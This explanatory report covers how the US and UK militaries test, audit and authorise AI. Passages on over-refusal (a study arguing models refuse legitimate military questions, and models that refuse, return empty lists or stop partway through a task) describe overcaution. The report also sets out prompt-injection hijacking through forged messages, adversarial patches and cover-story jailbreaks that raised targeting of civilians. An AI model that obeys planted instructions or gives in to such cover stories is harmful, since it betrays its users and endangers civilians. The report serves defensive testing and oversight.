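The full log of the assistant's work contains a copy of every message it has read, which may make it the most sensitive file in the ground station. Messages that are harmless individually can become secret when combined, because together they show where every unit is. The Department of Defense's guide warns data teams about this kind of aggregation. An auditor without the right security clearance can't read the log, and an enemy who stole it would have all the messages without needing to hijack the assistant.

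The army could keep the complete log on a classified network and a separate, shorter index of each attempt's time, version, verdict and fingerprint. Most auditors could recount the success rate from the index alone. A colleague with clearance could then recalculate the fingerprints for a random sample of attempts from the full log and confirm that nobody had changed those entries.

A message such as "convoy on northern road" is short and predictable, so an enemy with the index could calculate the fingerprints of thousands of likely messages and look for a match. Adding a secret random number to each message before calculating its fingerprint prevents this, provided the number stays in the classified log.

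Personal data cause a different conflict. The tailoring guide lists controls that limit personal information in records and reduce its use in testing, but an investigator may need the exact text that a model read. A military hospital could use invented patients in its tests, as the CDAO's pilot did, and keep those logs for years. Once the tool is in use, the logs will include real patients' data. The hospital might keep the full text for a short period and then keep only the records connected with a reported fault, but an attack that nobody notices during that period can no longer be investigated properly.

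Logs also cost money to store and read. The guide warns that attackers can flood a system with junk queries to make monitoring more expensive. If the army responded by keeping only a sample of messages, it might discard the forged one.

### What Congress requires of the Pentagon

The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, gave the Pentagon several new duties on AI security. Section 1512, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, required a department-wide policy within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. According to GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?*, the policy must cover security throughout a system's life, industry standards and staff training. Legis1, a service that tracks legislation, lists data poisoning, jailbreaks, counterfeit parts and unauthorised access among the risks the policy must address.

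Section 1513 orders a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI that the Pentagon buys. Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) quotes the provision. According to AGORA's summary, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the department must weigh the costs of its requirements against their benefits. The act also requires a standard way to assess the AI models the department already uses, according to LawAI, a legal research institute.

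A standard assessment could make authorisation files easier to compare, because two units would have to use the same definition of a successful attack for the same model. But the act also ordered the faster review mentioned above, and a reviewer with less time is more likely to check whether the documents are present than whether the red team tried hard enough.

The House Armed Services Committee's proposed text for the fiscal 2027 act would create a Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. This would fill a gap, because the finding about forged messages is recorded in one system's file, and another unit using the same model might never hear of it.

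### What civilian agencies must test

Civilian agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect, among other things, people's rights or safety. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices and must stop using any high-impact AI that doesn't comply.

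Before deploying such a system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects the results expected in real use. The clause on testing doesn't mention attackers, so a benefits office could test whether its chatbot judges honest applications correctly but never test it on an application with hidden instructions. The agency must also write an impact assessment, have it reviewed by someone in the agency who did not help develop the system, and obtain a signature from the person accepting the risk.

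Agencies need this signature in addition to the authorisation to operate, which an older OMB circular still requires. A weakness could therefore appear in the security file but not in the impact assessment, or the reverse, so an auditor has to read both.

An agency can avoid the minimum practices in two ways. Its chief AI officer can exempt a small, temporary pilot, or waive a requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and review it every year, and the agency must publish a summary where the law allows. An outsider can therefore learn that an agency skipped a test, which is more than most of the Pentagon's published rules on AI testing allow.

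The memorandum does not apply to AI that forms part of a national security system, a legal category that includes weapons, intelligence and military command systems. The drone would be exempt, and OMB refers agencies to the Pentagon's policies for such cases. The exemption depends on the system, not its owner. A chatbot giving medical advice in a military hospital would probably have to meet the minimum practices, because the memorandum presumes that AI used to diagnose or treat patients is high-impact.

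### When the supplier withholds details

OMB lets agencies that can't see a model's code, parameters or data test it in other ways. They may send the model questions and examine its answers, which is an ordinary black-box test, or give the supplier test data and receive the results. In the second case, the supplier sees the questions and marks the answers, a risk that Manual 5000.101 avoids with its independent test set. The agency should at least ask for every answer so that it can mark them itself.

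Agencies may get more information through contracts. A later memorandum, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), required agencies to add terms to contracts for language models and to give users a way to report outputs that break its principles. Suppliers must provide documents describing the model's training, risk controls and scores on tests of accuracy and bias, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*.

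*Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (The Vanguard USA, 2026), which relies on DefenseScoop's reporting, describes the contract templates the Pentagon issued for these rules on 20 October 2026. The templates allow for the possibility that a reseller knows less about a model than its developer. Under the OMB memorandum, a reseller may also have to disclose what it has added to the model, such as filters and standing instructions.

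The memorandum is meant to make models truthful and politically neutral. Its disclosures could also help a red team, since a change in the standing instructions can alter how often hijacking works. But a supplier could meet all these terms without revealing any results on hijacking. The memorandum doesn't bind national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply it to them. It expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

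When a supplier refuses to provide something, the army should record the refusal in the plan of action as an open weakness. For example, if the supplier won't provide a fingerprint of the model's parameters, the army can't prove that the version it tested is the one in use. Instead, it could send the assistant the same 100 forged messages every week. A jump from one success to nine would suggest that something had changed, even if the supplier hadn't announced a change. A steady result would be weaker evidence that nothing had changed.

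### Updates after approval

The Department of Defense's guide states that adding a model to an approved system does not usually require a new authorisation. The security team has to check that the model adds no unacceptable risk, and the authorising official determines whether the system needs a new authorisation decision, which it should get if the risk has changed.

This avoids repeating months of paperwork for a small update, and the pressure to do so will grow under the Pentagon's thirty-day deployment rule. But nobody knows whether the risk has changed until someone tests the new model. OMB's rules for civilian agencies have the same problem. They require reassessment after a "significant modification", defined as one that changes the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading, and an agency may need a new evaluation to find out whether an update meets that definition.

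The army could avoid the problem by choosing triggers that anyone can observe. In the example, a new model version requires a new test even if the supplier calls the change minor. Other triggers might be a new tool, a new source of messages or a rise in successes on the weekly set. The guide already advises organisations to define the conditions for retraining before a system enters service.

A system's surroundings can also change while its software stays the same. The Pentagon encourages units to reuse each other's authorisation files to save time, a practice known as reciprocity. Suppose a second unit reuses the drone's file but lets the assistant read emails from local civilians. The red team assumed in its threat model that an enemy needed a captured radio, but now an email address is enough. The guide tells the second unit to check that the evidence fits its own use, which the unit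 can do only if the file states the threat model.

### Complete paperwork for a weak test

A file can satisfy every control and still contain almost no evidence about the system's security. For example, another supplier might submit an assistant with a test plan, signed rules of engagement, protected logs and a report of no findings, but the logs show that its testers sent only three forged messages, once each. Even if each message had a 63% chance of working, all three would fail about 5% of the time. The first assistant's file looks worse because it records 18 successful attacks and an open weakness, but it contains far better evidence.

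The process tends to reward the second supplier. A weakness that nobody finds needs no owner, repair date or signature, so a poor red team makes authorisation quicker. To counter this, the army could require a cover page giving the number of attempts, the hours spent, the testers' access, who employed them, and who chose the attacks. An official with little technical knowledge could then see the problem with "three attempts, chosen by the supplier".

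The assessor could also test the red team. Engineers could prepare a copy of the assistant with a known weakness and include it among the systems to attack without telling the testers which one it is. If the testers report no findings on that copy, a clean report on the real assistant is weak evidence that it is secure. Finding the planted weakness would rule out the worst testing failures, though the testers could still miss other weaknesses.

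An auditor also needs to check that people follow the controls listed in the file. PubKGroup's *JAIC Has More Work To Do in Developing Artificial Intelligence Standards* reports that the Pentagon's inspector general concluded that military organisations and contractors must implement security controls around the department's AI work. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the CDAO's predecessor, led that work at the time. For the drone, the auditor could ask the unit for last Tuesday's log, pick a message and see whether the record shows what the assistant did next.

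## The British Ministry of Defence's rules for dependable AI

The UK Ministry of Defence sets out its rules for AI in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), also known as Joint Service Publication 936 or JSP 936. The rules build on an existing practice in British defence projects, which must explain what their evidence proves when they argue that a system is safe. An authorisation file can contain plenty of evidence without that explanation.

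The ministry has published only the first part of the rules, a directive that uses "must" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. The second part, which contains guidance including a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not available to the public, according to *JSP 936*, a page on a website about military AI ethics. The directive also replaces references to some internal policies, including one on security, with a placeholder. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether another document has stricter rules on testing AI systems by attacking them.

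The current version of the directive dates from November 2024. The ministry plans to review it at least every two years, but no later version appears to be public as of late 2026. The ministry called the directive an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were still in development. A project that can't meet a requirement must assess and manage the extra risk.

### Who must follow the rules, and who approves a system

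JSP 936 binds all the ministry's staff, from researchers to the soldiers who use a system, and binds suppliers through their contracts. It applies to a system from the first idea until disposal. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025), the defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that AI the ministry buys must meet the same standards as AI it develops itself.

Unlike the Pentagon's Manual 5000.101, the directive covers generative AI. The drone's detector would be in scope as object recognition for reconnaissance, and the language-model assistant as decision support. Common office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot are out of scope if the risk from their output is low. This exemption is sensible for meeting minutes, but an analyst who pasted the drone's reports into an office tool would be using it for decision support, and perhaps nobody else would know that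 the risk needed assessing.

Each large organisation within the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. *Laying the Groundwork* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2025) reports that the Army, the Royal Navy, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) and 14 others had done so by October 2025. These officers make sure their organisation has people and procedures for managing AI risks, but do not test or certify systems. Each organisation's board must also send the Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, a yearly statement with evidence that an auditor could check.

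At the start of a project, staff must assess its ethical risks, which include harm from unreliable or insecure AI. They combine impact and likelihood into one rating, which determines who has to approve the project:

| Risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Under Secretary, or ministers in exceptional cases |
| Major | A body that oversees the whole ministry, such as its investment committee |
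| Moderate or minor | The organisation running the project, which may delegate the decision |

The rating uses residual risk, meaning the risk that remains if the protective measures work as intended. Suppose the drone's assistant would be a severe risk without protection but only a moderate one with a filter that blocks forged messages. The Army could then approve it without asking anyone higher up, and the directive does not require anyone to attack the filter first. If a red team later got past the filter in one attempt out of five, the rating would be wrong, and the Army would have approved a system that needed higher approval.

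### What projects must test and record

The directive requires three separate datasets. Developers train the model on one and test it on another, and a separate team uses the third to verify the result. The ministry recommends collecting the third dataset separately, but a project may split a single collection into three. If that collection only shows lorries in summer, the separate team won't discover that the detector fails in snow.

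Projects must show that the AI works throughout its operational design domain (the range of conditions it is meant for) and behaves safely outside it. After retraining a model, they must test its old abilities as well as its new ones. Once the system is in use, staff must monitor its performance and surroundings at an "appropriate" rate, which the directive leaves them to choose.

Projects must analyse conventional security threats as well as poisoned training data and inputs designed to mislead the model. The analysis should also cover suppliers and the computers on which developers build the system. Staff must tell the risk owner, the person who accepts the remaining risk, about every known vulnerability they have not removed.

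The directive doesn't mention red teams or specify a number of attempts, an access level or what counts as a successful attack. Manual 5000.101 doesn't specify these either, but it does require testers to carry out several named kinds of attack. A British project might try to satisfy the rule on analysis with a desk study of possible attacks. An assessor could object that the AI must be "demonstrably" robust and secure, and that a desk study does little to show this. The ministry also has a *Red Teaming Handbook*, but it is a general guide to solving problems and making decisions.

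The record-keeping rules are strongest on data. Staff must record where the data came from and control every version that affects the model's output. When they hand over a model, they must also pass on its known errors and weaknesses. For projects with a major or higher risk, they should record why they chose AI over existing technology, so an auditor could check whether they considered alternatives. But the directive doesn't tell testers to log each attack attempt.

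The Defence AI Centre, which promotes the use of AI across the ministry, later published a handbook with more practical help. It includes templates for model cards and system cards, which cover the system around the model. The lawyer Tom Whittaker writes in *AI and Defence* that the handbook treats assurance as a repeated process.

### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and environment. It starts with one claim about the whole system. The author divides this into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for a test, calculation or inspection to support it. The author also states the assumptions, for example that the enemy has no access to the ground station. A reader can then challenge the evidence for any claim, an assumption, or the reasoning that connects the smaller claims to the main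 one.

JSP 936 refers projects to Defence Standard 00-056, the ministry's standard for managing safety, which defines "safe" as "freedom from unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm". Projects must add AI-specific risks, including security risks such as data poisoning, to the safety case for the wider system.

An assurance case has the same structure but can also cover other qualities, such as security or fairness. Powell and Oswald (2024) proposed making one the central document for deciding whether British national security organisations should deploy an AI system.

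### What happens to the argument when an attack succeeds

Suppose the drone project claims that its system is acceptably safe for warning the bridge's defenders of convoys, even if the enemy has captured one radio. The project and the risk owner have agreed on a limit. When the enemy sends a forged message to hide a convoy, the defenders may miss the warning at most 5% of the time. The argument rests on three smaller claims:

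| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The detector finds the convoy | Test flights in different weather, with and without camouflage |
| A forged message can't make the assistant leave the convoy out of its summary | The red team's attempts to do this |
| If the assistant does leave it out, the analyst finds it in a separate list | Trials with analysts |

The red team's result is evidence for or against the second claim. If all 100 attempts had failed, that would have supported a weaker version of the claim, that such messages work less than about 3% of the time. In the authorisation example, 22 of 100 new messages succeeded, so the second claim is false, and good results from the test flights can't make up for that. The project can repair the assistant and test it again, stop it from reading messages, or rewrite the claim and rely more on the analyst.

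If the project chooses to rely on the analyst, it has to calculate how often the defenders would miss the warning. The analysts missed the convoy in two of 20 trials, or 10%. Leaving aside detector failures, the defenders would miss the warning in 22% × 10% = 2.2% of cases, which is within the limit. But with so few trials, the analysts' true miss rate could be as high as 32%, and the defenders would then miss 7% of warnings, which is over the limit. If the analysts missed five convoys in 50 trials, also 10%, their true miss rate could be only as high as about 22%. The defenders would then miss at most 4.8% of warnings, just within the limit, if the 22% rate for the forged messages is accurate.

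That calculation also assumes the enemy sends one forged message per convoy. With five independent messages, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.78^5, or 71%, and the defenders would miss about 7% of warnings even if the analysts' miss rate really is 10%. The project would have to give up the main claim unless it could show that the ground station stops the enemy from sending five, perhaps by blocking a suspicious sender.

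The safety case shows the official which other claims and assumptions now have to be true, whereas a bare test report would give only the 22% figure. The safety case may also show that the project's risk rating was too low and that someone more senior has to approve it.

### Who can judge the argument

A project can combine flights, attacks and trials with people in its safety case, but this flexibility also makes the case hard to judge. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), a paper from the ExamAI research project, describes assurance cases as flexible and cost-efficient because developers can concentrate on what contributes to safety. But it also reports that objective criteria for accepting one are difficult to find. In the drone example, one auditor might accept 20 trials with analysts while another might ask for 50. The paper adds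 that writing and auditing such a case requires considerable expertise in both safety and data science.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* describes the ministry's work on responsible AI as being at a "formative stage" and reports that its responsible AI officers considered the supply of qualified and experienced staff their most significant challenge. Without enough experts of its own, a buyer may have to trust the supplier's argument. Powell and Oswald quote a warning that the process can become "a rubber-stamping exercise" if buyers do not examine it closely enough.

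Contracts could require suppliers to provide better evidence, especially after updates. But according to *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, a paper from the American think tank CSIS, the duty to reassess modified models does not yet translate into concrete contract terms.

In the United States, an agency separate from the developer must run the operational tests, whereas a British project must defend an argument and can choose much of the evidence for it. The American approach makes it more likely that someone outside the project will attack the system, but it depends on an oversight office that has lost most of its civilian staff. The British approach covers more kinds of AI and requires a project to explain how each result bears on the intended use, but a well-written argument may persuade an official even though nobody has seriously tried to break the system. The two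 approaches overlap. JSP 936 calls for a separate verification team, and *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which addresses the US Department of Defense, organises evidence around explicit "assurance claims". An independent, American-style attack would be excellent evidence for the second claim in the drone's safety case.

### British trials of attacks on AI

The Ministry of Defence has published its rules and described some trials, but unlike Britain's civilian AI Security Institute, it has released almost no results.

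The best-documented trial is TORVICE, which Australia, Britain and the United States held at the Cultana Training Area in South Australia from 4 September to 5 October 2023. According to Janes (2024), the vehicles were two British Viking robots and three American vehicles, a Jeep and two Ford Raptors, which used self-driving software developed by the US Army. The vehicles were unarmed and carried out missions such as scouting a route and simulating long-range strikes. Australian scientists attacked them with electronic warfare, lasers and interference with positioning and timing signals, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2024).

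The attacks were carried out by people from a country that had not supplied the vehicles, which was a strength of the design. Dstl reported "a large number of missions", but no figures appear to be public for how many failed, with or without an attack. The attacks interfered with the signals that reach a vehicle, so they could show whether its software copes with bad data, but not whether an enemy could fool the model with a pattern designed for that purpose.

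Dstl has worked on such patterns with the British company Advai. *Breaking AI to Make it Better*, a case study from DASA, the defence innovation fund that supported Advai, quotes the company's chief executive, David Sully, as saying that a printed pattern could make a drone's software read a van as a tree or miss a vehicle. Advai can design these patterns with or without access to the model's internal details. It can also make them look like existing patterns, which matters because an analyst might notice a garish patch even if the detector didn't. The case study is promotional and gives no success rates. Comparing patterns designed with and without access to the model's internal details would help answer a question that DARPA set out to study in SABER.

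Another Dstl trial collected data for target recognition. About 200 people spent five days at Portland Harbour recording infrared and radar data from ships, ground vehicles and aircraft, according to Dstl's *Largest ever UK defence AI trial conducted across land sea and air*. Such recordings could give projects more realistic test data, but a good score on them would be weak evidence that a system can withstand deliberate attacks.

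Advai also helped the Defence AI Centre build the AI Model Arena, a platform for comparing suppliers' models. The Centre's November 2025 announcement, *Launching the AI Model Arena*, describes a system that can assess up to 100 models at once for performance, reliability, robustness and security. The Arena follows a Royal Navy project that tested several suppliers' models side by side. It went live in March 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence*.

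The Arena is a reasonable way to choose which models to test more fully before deployment. The centre also claimed that automated testing would eventually "deliver the same insight" as more intensive reviews, but this is doubtful for security because new attacks may succeed where known ones fail, as in CAISI's agent-hijacking test. Suppliers receive feedback to help them improve their models, and may learn to pass the Arena's particular tests unless the centre keeps changing them. The centre does not appear to have published the attacks it uses or any model's score.

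## Commercial chatbots on Pentagon networks and the thirty-day deployment rule

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, to make it possible to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. The order is part of the Department of War's AI strategy (2026), which covers chatbots for three million staff and AI agents that support commanders at every stage from planning a campaign to striking a target.

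### What Hegseth ordered, and what a board may waive

GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* describes the rule as a duty to deploy each new frontier model within 30 days. Hegseth's wording is looser. He told the CDAO to agree a schedule with suppliers that "enables" deployment in that time, and to make this a main criterion when it buys models. The Pentagon could follow the rule and still hold a particular model back. But the CDAO must report every month how fast the strategy's seven leading projects deploy AI, and Hegseth did not ask for a monthly figure on successful attacks or failed tests. Officials judged on speed have a reason to treat the 30 days as a deadline.

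Hegseth also listed testing, certification and authorisations to operate among the areas where the Pentagon must eliminate "blockers". A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, and may waive any requirement not set by statute.

The board can't waive the law that requires the operational test office to approve the test plan for a major weapon and report on the results before full production. It also can't waive Congress's demand for a standard way to assess the department's AI models. Manual 5000.101 is the department's own policy, so the board could presumably set aside its rules on attacks, retesting and independent data. The manual leaves out generative AI, so the board would have less to set aside for a chatbot. Even where a statute requires a test, policy usually determines the number of attempts and the attackers'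 access.

Civilian agencies must publish a summary of their waivers, but the strategy doesn't require the board to do so. Unless the Pentagon records each waiver in the system's authorisation file, an auditor may not be able to tell whether the board waived a missing test or somebody forgot to run it.

### The president's memorandum of June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, requires national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available "without delay". It also requires them to rigorously test the AI they adopt and make sure it is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

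Trump gave the director of national intelligence and the defence secretary, acting through the director of the NSA, 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit standard methods for testing AI. The agencies may classify these methods. Other officials had 90 days to write a policy for AI in national security systems that follows the rules for civilian agencies as closely as appropriate. Such a policy could subject the invented drone to requirements like those in OMB's memorandum, which exempts the drone. The president also asked for a plan that includes an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

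One clause could help testers a great deal. It requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no supplier can materially change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The government can then test each material change before approving it.

### Which models are on the networks

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, its portal for commercial chatbots, in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. On 1 May 2026 it raised the number of companies cleared to supply frontier AI on its most highly classified networks from one to eight, according to Kane and Chaudhry in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026). The Pentagon needed replacements for Anthropic's Claude after a dispute over the company's limits on the model's use. On 31 August officials added versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to GenAI.mil, as Vincent reports in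 *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). They had promised both in December, so connecting them took almost nine months, though updates to a model already on the portal should be much quicker.

The security result in the August announcements is clearance at Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's highest level for cloud services that hold sensitive but unclassified data. The clearance covers how the data and computers are protected and is not a red-team result for the chatbot. ChatGPT Mil, the military version, is meant for documents on planning, policy, logistics and administration. An enemy might plant an instruction in one of those documents, and a well-protected server would still pass it to the model.

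| Systems | What is on the public record | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Mil and Grok on GenAI.mil | Clearance at Impact Level 5 | Whether a planted instruction can hijack them |
| Models from eight companies on classified networks | Permission to run there | Who attacked them, with what access and how many times |
| Commercial models from some of the same companies | Attacks and tests by outsiders, including AISI | Whether the military versions behave the same way |

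The military versions can have different instructions, tools and safeguards, so an official can't simply apply the results in the last row to them.

### Fitting a red-team test into 30 days

Suppose the drone unit wants to give its assistant a new language model, which the supplier releases on a Monday. The next 30 days, counting that Monday, contain 22 working days. An operational test might use them like this:

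| Days | Step | What the army can automate or prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Agree the rules of engagement, the threat model and the definition of success; book the red team and the analysts | Everything |
| 1–3 | Install the model on a copy of the ground station and record its version and settings | Most of it, if the supplier delivers on time |
| 4–5 | Run stored attacks on the old and new models | Almost everything |
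| 8–12 | Spend 40 hours devising new attacks on the new model | Software can produce variations, but people have to find some of the ideas |
| 15–19 | Run missions with analysts while the red team attacks | The scenarios, but not the analysts' time |
| 22–24 | Limit the damage with controls outside the model | Some controls, such as a separate list of sightings |
| 25–26 | Attack the repaired system again with old and new methods | The old attacks only |
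| 29–30 | Read the file and decide | The tables and logs, but not the decision |

Testers can easily run the stored attacks within the thirty days. Telling a 12% success rate from a 6% rate takes about 350 attempts on each version, as calculated earlier. At two minutes each, all 700 attempts take a little over 23 hours and can run unattended. An evaluation harness like the one the Pentagon requested in March would make this step routine.

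The trials with analysts take much longer. If the army has two copies of the ground station and a trial lasts half a day, it can run four trials a day and 20 in a week. Even if no analyst misses a convoy in those 20 trials, the true miss rate could be as high as 14%. To bring that upper limit below 5%, the army would need 59 trials without a miss, which would take 15 working days. Installing the model and attacking it take another ten, for a total of 25 when only 22 are available.

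The thirty-day schedule also leaves no time to deal with a serious failure. If the red team finds a weakness that only retraining can reduce, the supplier will return a new model, and most of the tests will have to be repeated. The official could then reject the model, approve it with strict conditions or keep using the old one.

The number of suppliers makes this harder. If eight companies each released a major model every two months, and the army tested them all this way, it would be running four tests at any time, which would occupy four red teams and 80 analysts a month.

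The army could start testing earlier if suppliers gave it access to models before release, as some already do for CAISI. It could also approve a new model quickly for drafting documents and keep the old one in the drone's assistant until the operational test is finished. Hegseth objects to models that are "months or years old", but his order allows this arrangement because the newest model would still be available within 30 days, though without permission to order flights.

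### Vals AI's test of commercial models

In November 2026 Vals AI, an outside company, showed how much the behaviour of these models can vary. Its *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) describes three experiments on whether commercial models would help to find military targets. The company tested 14 models from eight developers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026).

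In the first experiment, the researchers simulated a battlefield in eastern Ukraine with soldiers, armoured vehicles, civilians, ambulances and medics. They took images from almost 200 camera positions and asked models to mark military targets. In the second, they asked models whether drone images showed people. After each positive answer, they simulated a strike and showed the model the result. The third used real satellite images of Minab in Iran, where a school stands next to a military complex. An American strike hit the school in February 2026 and killed more than 150 civilians, most of them children.

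Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in the drone images in 71% of responses, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro did so in 79%, according to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 6%. When the researchers added a false cover story that made the task seem harmless, GPT-6 Astra's rate rose to 92%, according to IBTimes UK's *Claude's Terrifying Drone Warfare Weakness Revealed*. No automatic filter blocked any of the requests.

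These percentages are not error rates, because the scenes contained real military targets as well as civilians, and a model that marked only an armoured vehicle would count the same as one that marked an ambulance. Vals AI found that models often marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers, but it did not specifically evaluate the models' accuracy or whether they followed the law of war.

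The satellite test comes closer to measuring a definite mistake. Each model was given the task 32 times, according to a Bloomberg report that NDTV reprinted as *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*. Opus 5.5 marked the school as a military objective 22 times. Three OpenAI models never did so without the cover story, but did so 9, 11 and 13 times with it. A model that makes no mistakes in 32 independent attempts could still have a true error rate of up to 9%. All the attempts covered one small area, so they can't show how often a model would mark a different school.

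The researchers used commercial versions and had no access to the government ones. They also left out the legal checks and human supervision that surround real targeting. Anthropic objected that the study tested image recognition, not Claude's competence in a military operation. This does limit what the results show, though a targeting system that used the model would depend on its image recognition.

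### Compliance and refusal as failures

Vals AI was mainly worried about misuse, especially by non-state armed groups. It told several developers about the problem on 1 November and delayed publication for two weeks, and one developer called the problem among the most serious gaps in its safeguards, according to CNews' *ИИ-модели OpenAI, Anthropic и Google при тестировании наводили дроны на скорую* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic said that the tested uses broke their rules and that they were preparing more safeguards.

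An authorised military user may see a model's refusal to answer as a failure. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) argue that today's models refuse many legitimate military questions, and that troops need accurate answers in dangerous situations where time is short. They use a benchmark written by veterans to measure how often models refuse.

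| What the model does | Developer of a public chatbot | Authorised military analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Marks an enemy armoured vehicle | Failure, because the safeguards allowed a banned use | Success |
| Refuses to answer | Success | Failure, but an obvious one |
| Returns an empty list although a vehicle is visible | Possibly a success | Failure that looks like an answer |
| Marks an ambulance | Failure | Failure that could kill people |

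CNews reports that in ordinary conditions OpenAI's models mostly refused or returned empty lists. An empty list may be the most dangerous result for the drone unit. If the drone's assistant returned one because of a safeguard, the analyst might conclude that the road was clear, and the bridge's defenders would get no warning. After a refusal, the analyst would at least know to look at the video.

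A late refusal causes trouble too. In the second experiment, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra stopped helping after several steps. A developer might be relieved that they stopped at all, but a commander would want to know before the mission whether the model might stop halfway, so that someone is ready to take over.

A single success rate can't serve both groups. A test that penalized only refusals would give a perfect score to a model that obeyed every request, including an enemy's forged message, while a model that refused everything would get a perfect score if only compliance were penalized. Testers for the military need to record at least three rates separately: how often the model refuses legitimate tasks, how often it marks people or buildings it shouldn't, and how often an outsider can make it act against its user. They should also name the user and the permitted tasks in the file, because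 otherwise nobody can tell which refusals were mistakes.

The Pentagon has largely decided against refusals by AI models. Hegseth ordered it to use models without usage policies that limit lawful military work, and to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts within 180 days. The Intercept (2026) highlighted the phrase "minimal refusal" in connection with OpenAI's military contract. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, thought it probably meant few safeguards or none. The consumer version of ChatGPT, by contrast, refused to help rank targets for drone strikes.

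Michael has argued that developers of models that can carry out cyberattacks have a responsibility to be careful about the models' "weaponization potential", according to Stassis in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (2026). His position is consistent with the strategy if the public and the military get different versions, but then a test of the public version is weaker evidence about the military one. If developers make their public models refuse more requests after the Vals AI study, the two versions will differ even more.

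Someone still has to decide what the military version should refuse. According to Fudan University's summary of a Reuters report, Google's classified agreement of April 2026 allows "any lawful government purpose" and includes wording against autonomous weapons without proper human supervision, but gives Google no veto over lawful operations. Dorsey (2026) argues in *Testing the Limits* that the companies' red lines set a low bar because they concentrate on fully autonomous weapons and draw attention away from tools that help people select and rank targets. The drone's assistant is much closer to such a tool than to an autonomous weapon, so such a red line would probably not affect it.

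### Whether the speed is worth the risk

Officials argue that the military has been too slow to adopt AI. Michael said the department had "historically not deployed AI to its full potential", and in his memorandum the president blamed earlier administrations for bureaucracy that kept good technology from troops. Hegseth told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

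He gave no estimate of either risk, and which is greater depends on the task. A clerk with a year-old chatbot loses time every day, and a badly drafted travel form does little harm. Mistakes in targeting are far more serious. US Central Command used Claude to help generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran, according to Kane and Chaudhry. A 1% error rate on such a list would mean about ten mistaken targets in a day unless people caught them.

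Rapid deployment is also easier to justify when new models are safer than the ones they replace, as they sometimes are. CAISI found that an updated Claude resisted known hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor, though new attacks then succeeded against it. But Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, marked at least one target in 6% of responses to the satellite images, and Opus 5.5 did so in 92%. Over the same period the rate for xAI's Grok fell from 44% to 13%, according to NDTV. An assessment of the old model would have been a poor guide to the new one, whether the buyer wanted a high rate or a low one.

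Kane and Chaudhry accept that the Pentagon had to remove many of its barriers, but argue that it has not built up the staff and equipment to evaluate what it deploys. The cuts to the operational test office and the vacancies in the CDAO's responsible-AI division support their argument. They also point out that the department missed its own July deadline for demonstrating the seven leading projects. This suggests that removing requirements was not enough to make the projects fast, though it doesn't show what delayed them.

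Some of their criticism of the president's memorandum goes too far. The requirement to deploy new models within thirty days, which they attribute to the memorandum, comes from Hegseth's strategy. They also complain that the memorandum names no office responsible for assurance, but it assigns the testing methods and the assurance strategy to named officials with deadlines, though it divides the work among several agencies. They are right that it directs no money to the work. Their figures for how often models invent facts come from a benchmark published in April 2025, so the figures cover models that the thirty-day rule is supposed to replace.

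Their most interesting argument is that rushed testing defeats its own purpose, because troops will stop trusting a model with unknown faults and work around it. This is plausible, but they give no example. They also warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's confident answers too much, which would keep people using a faulty model. Both reactions could happen, perhaps in different units.

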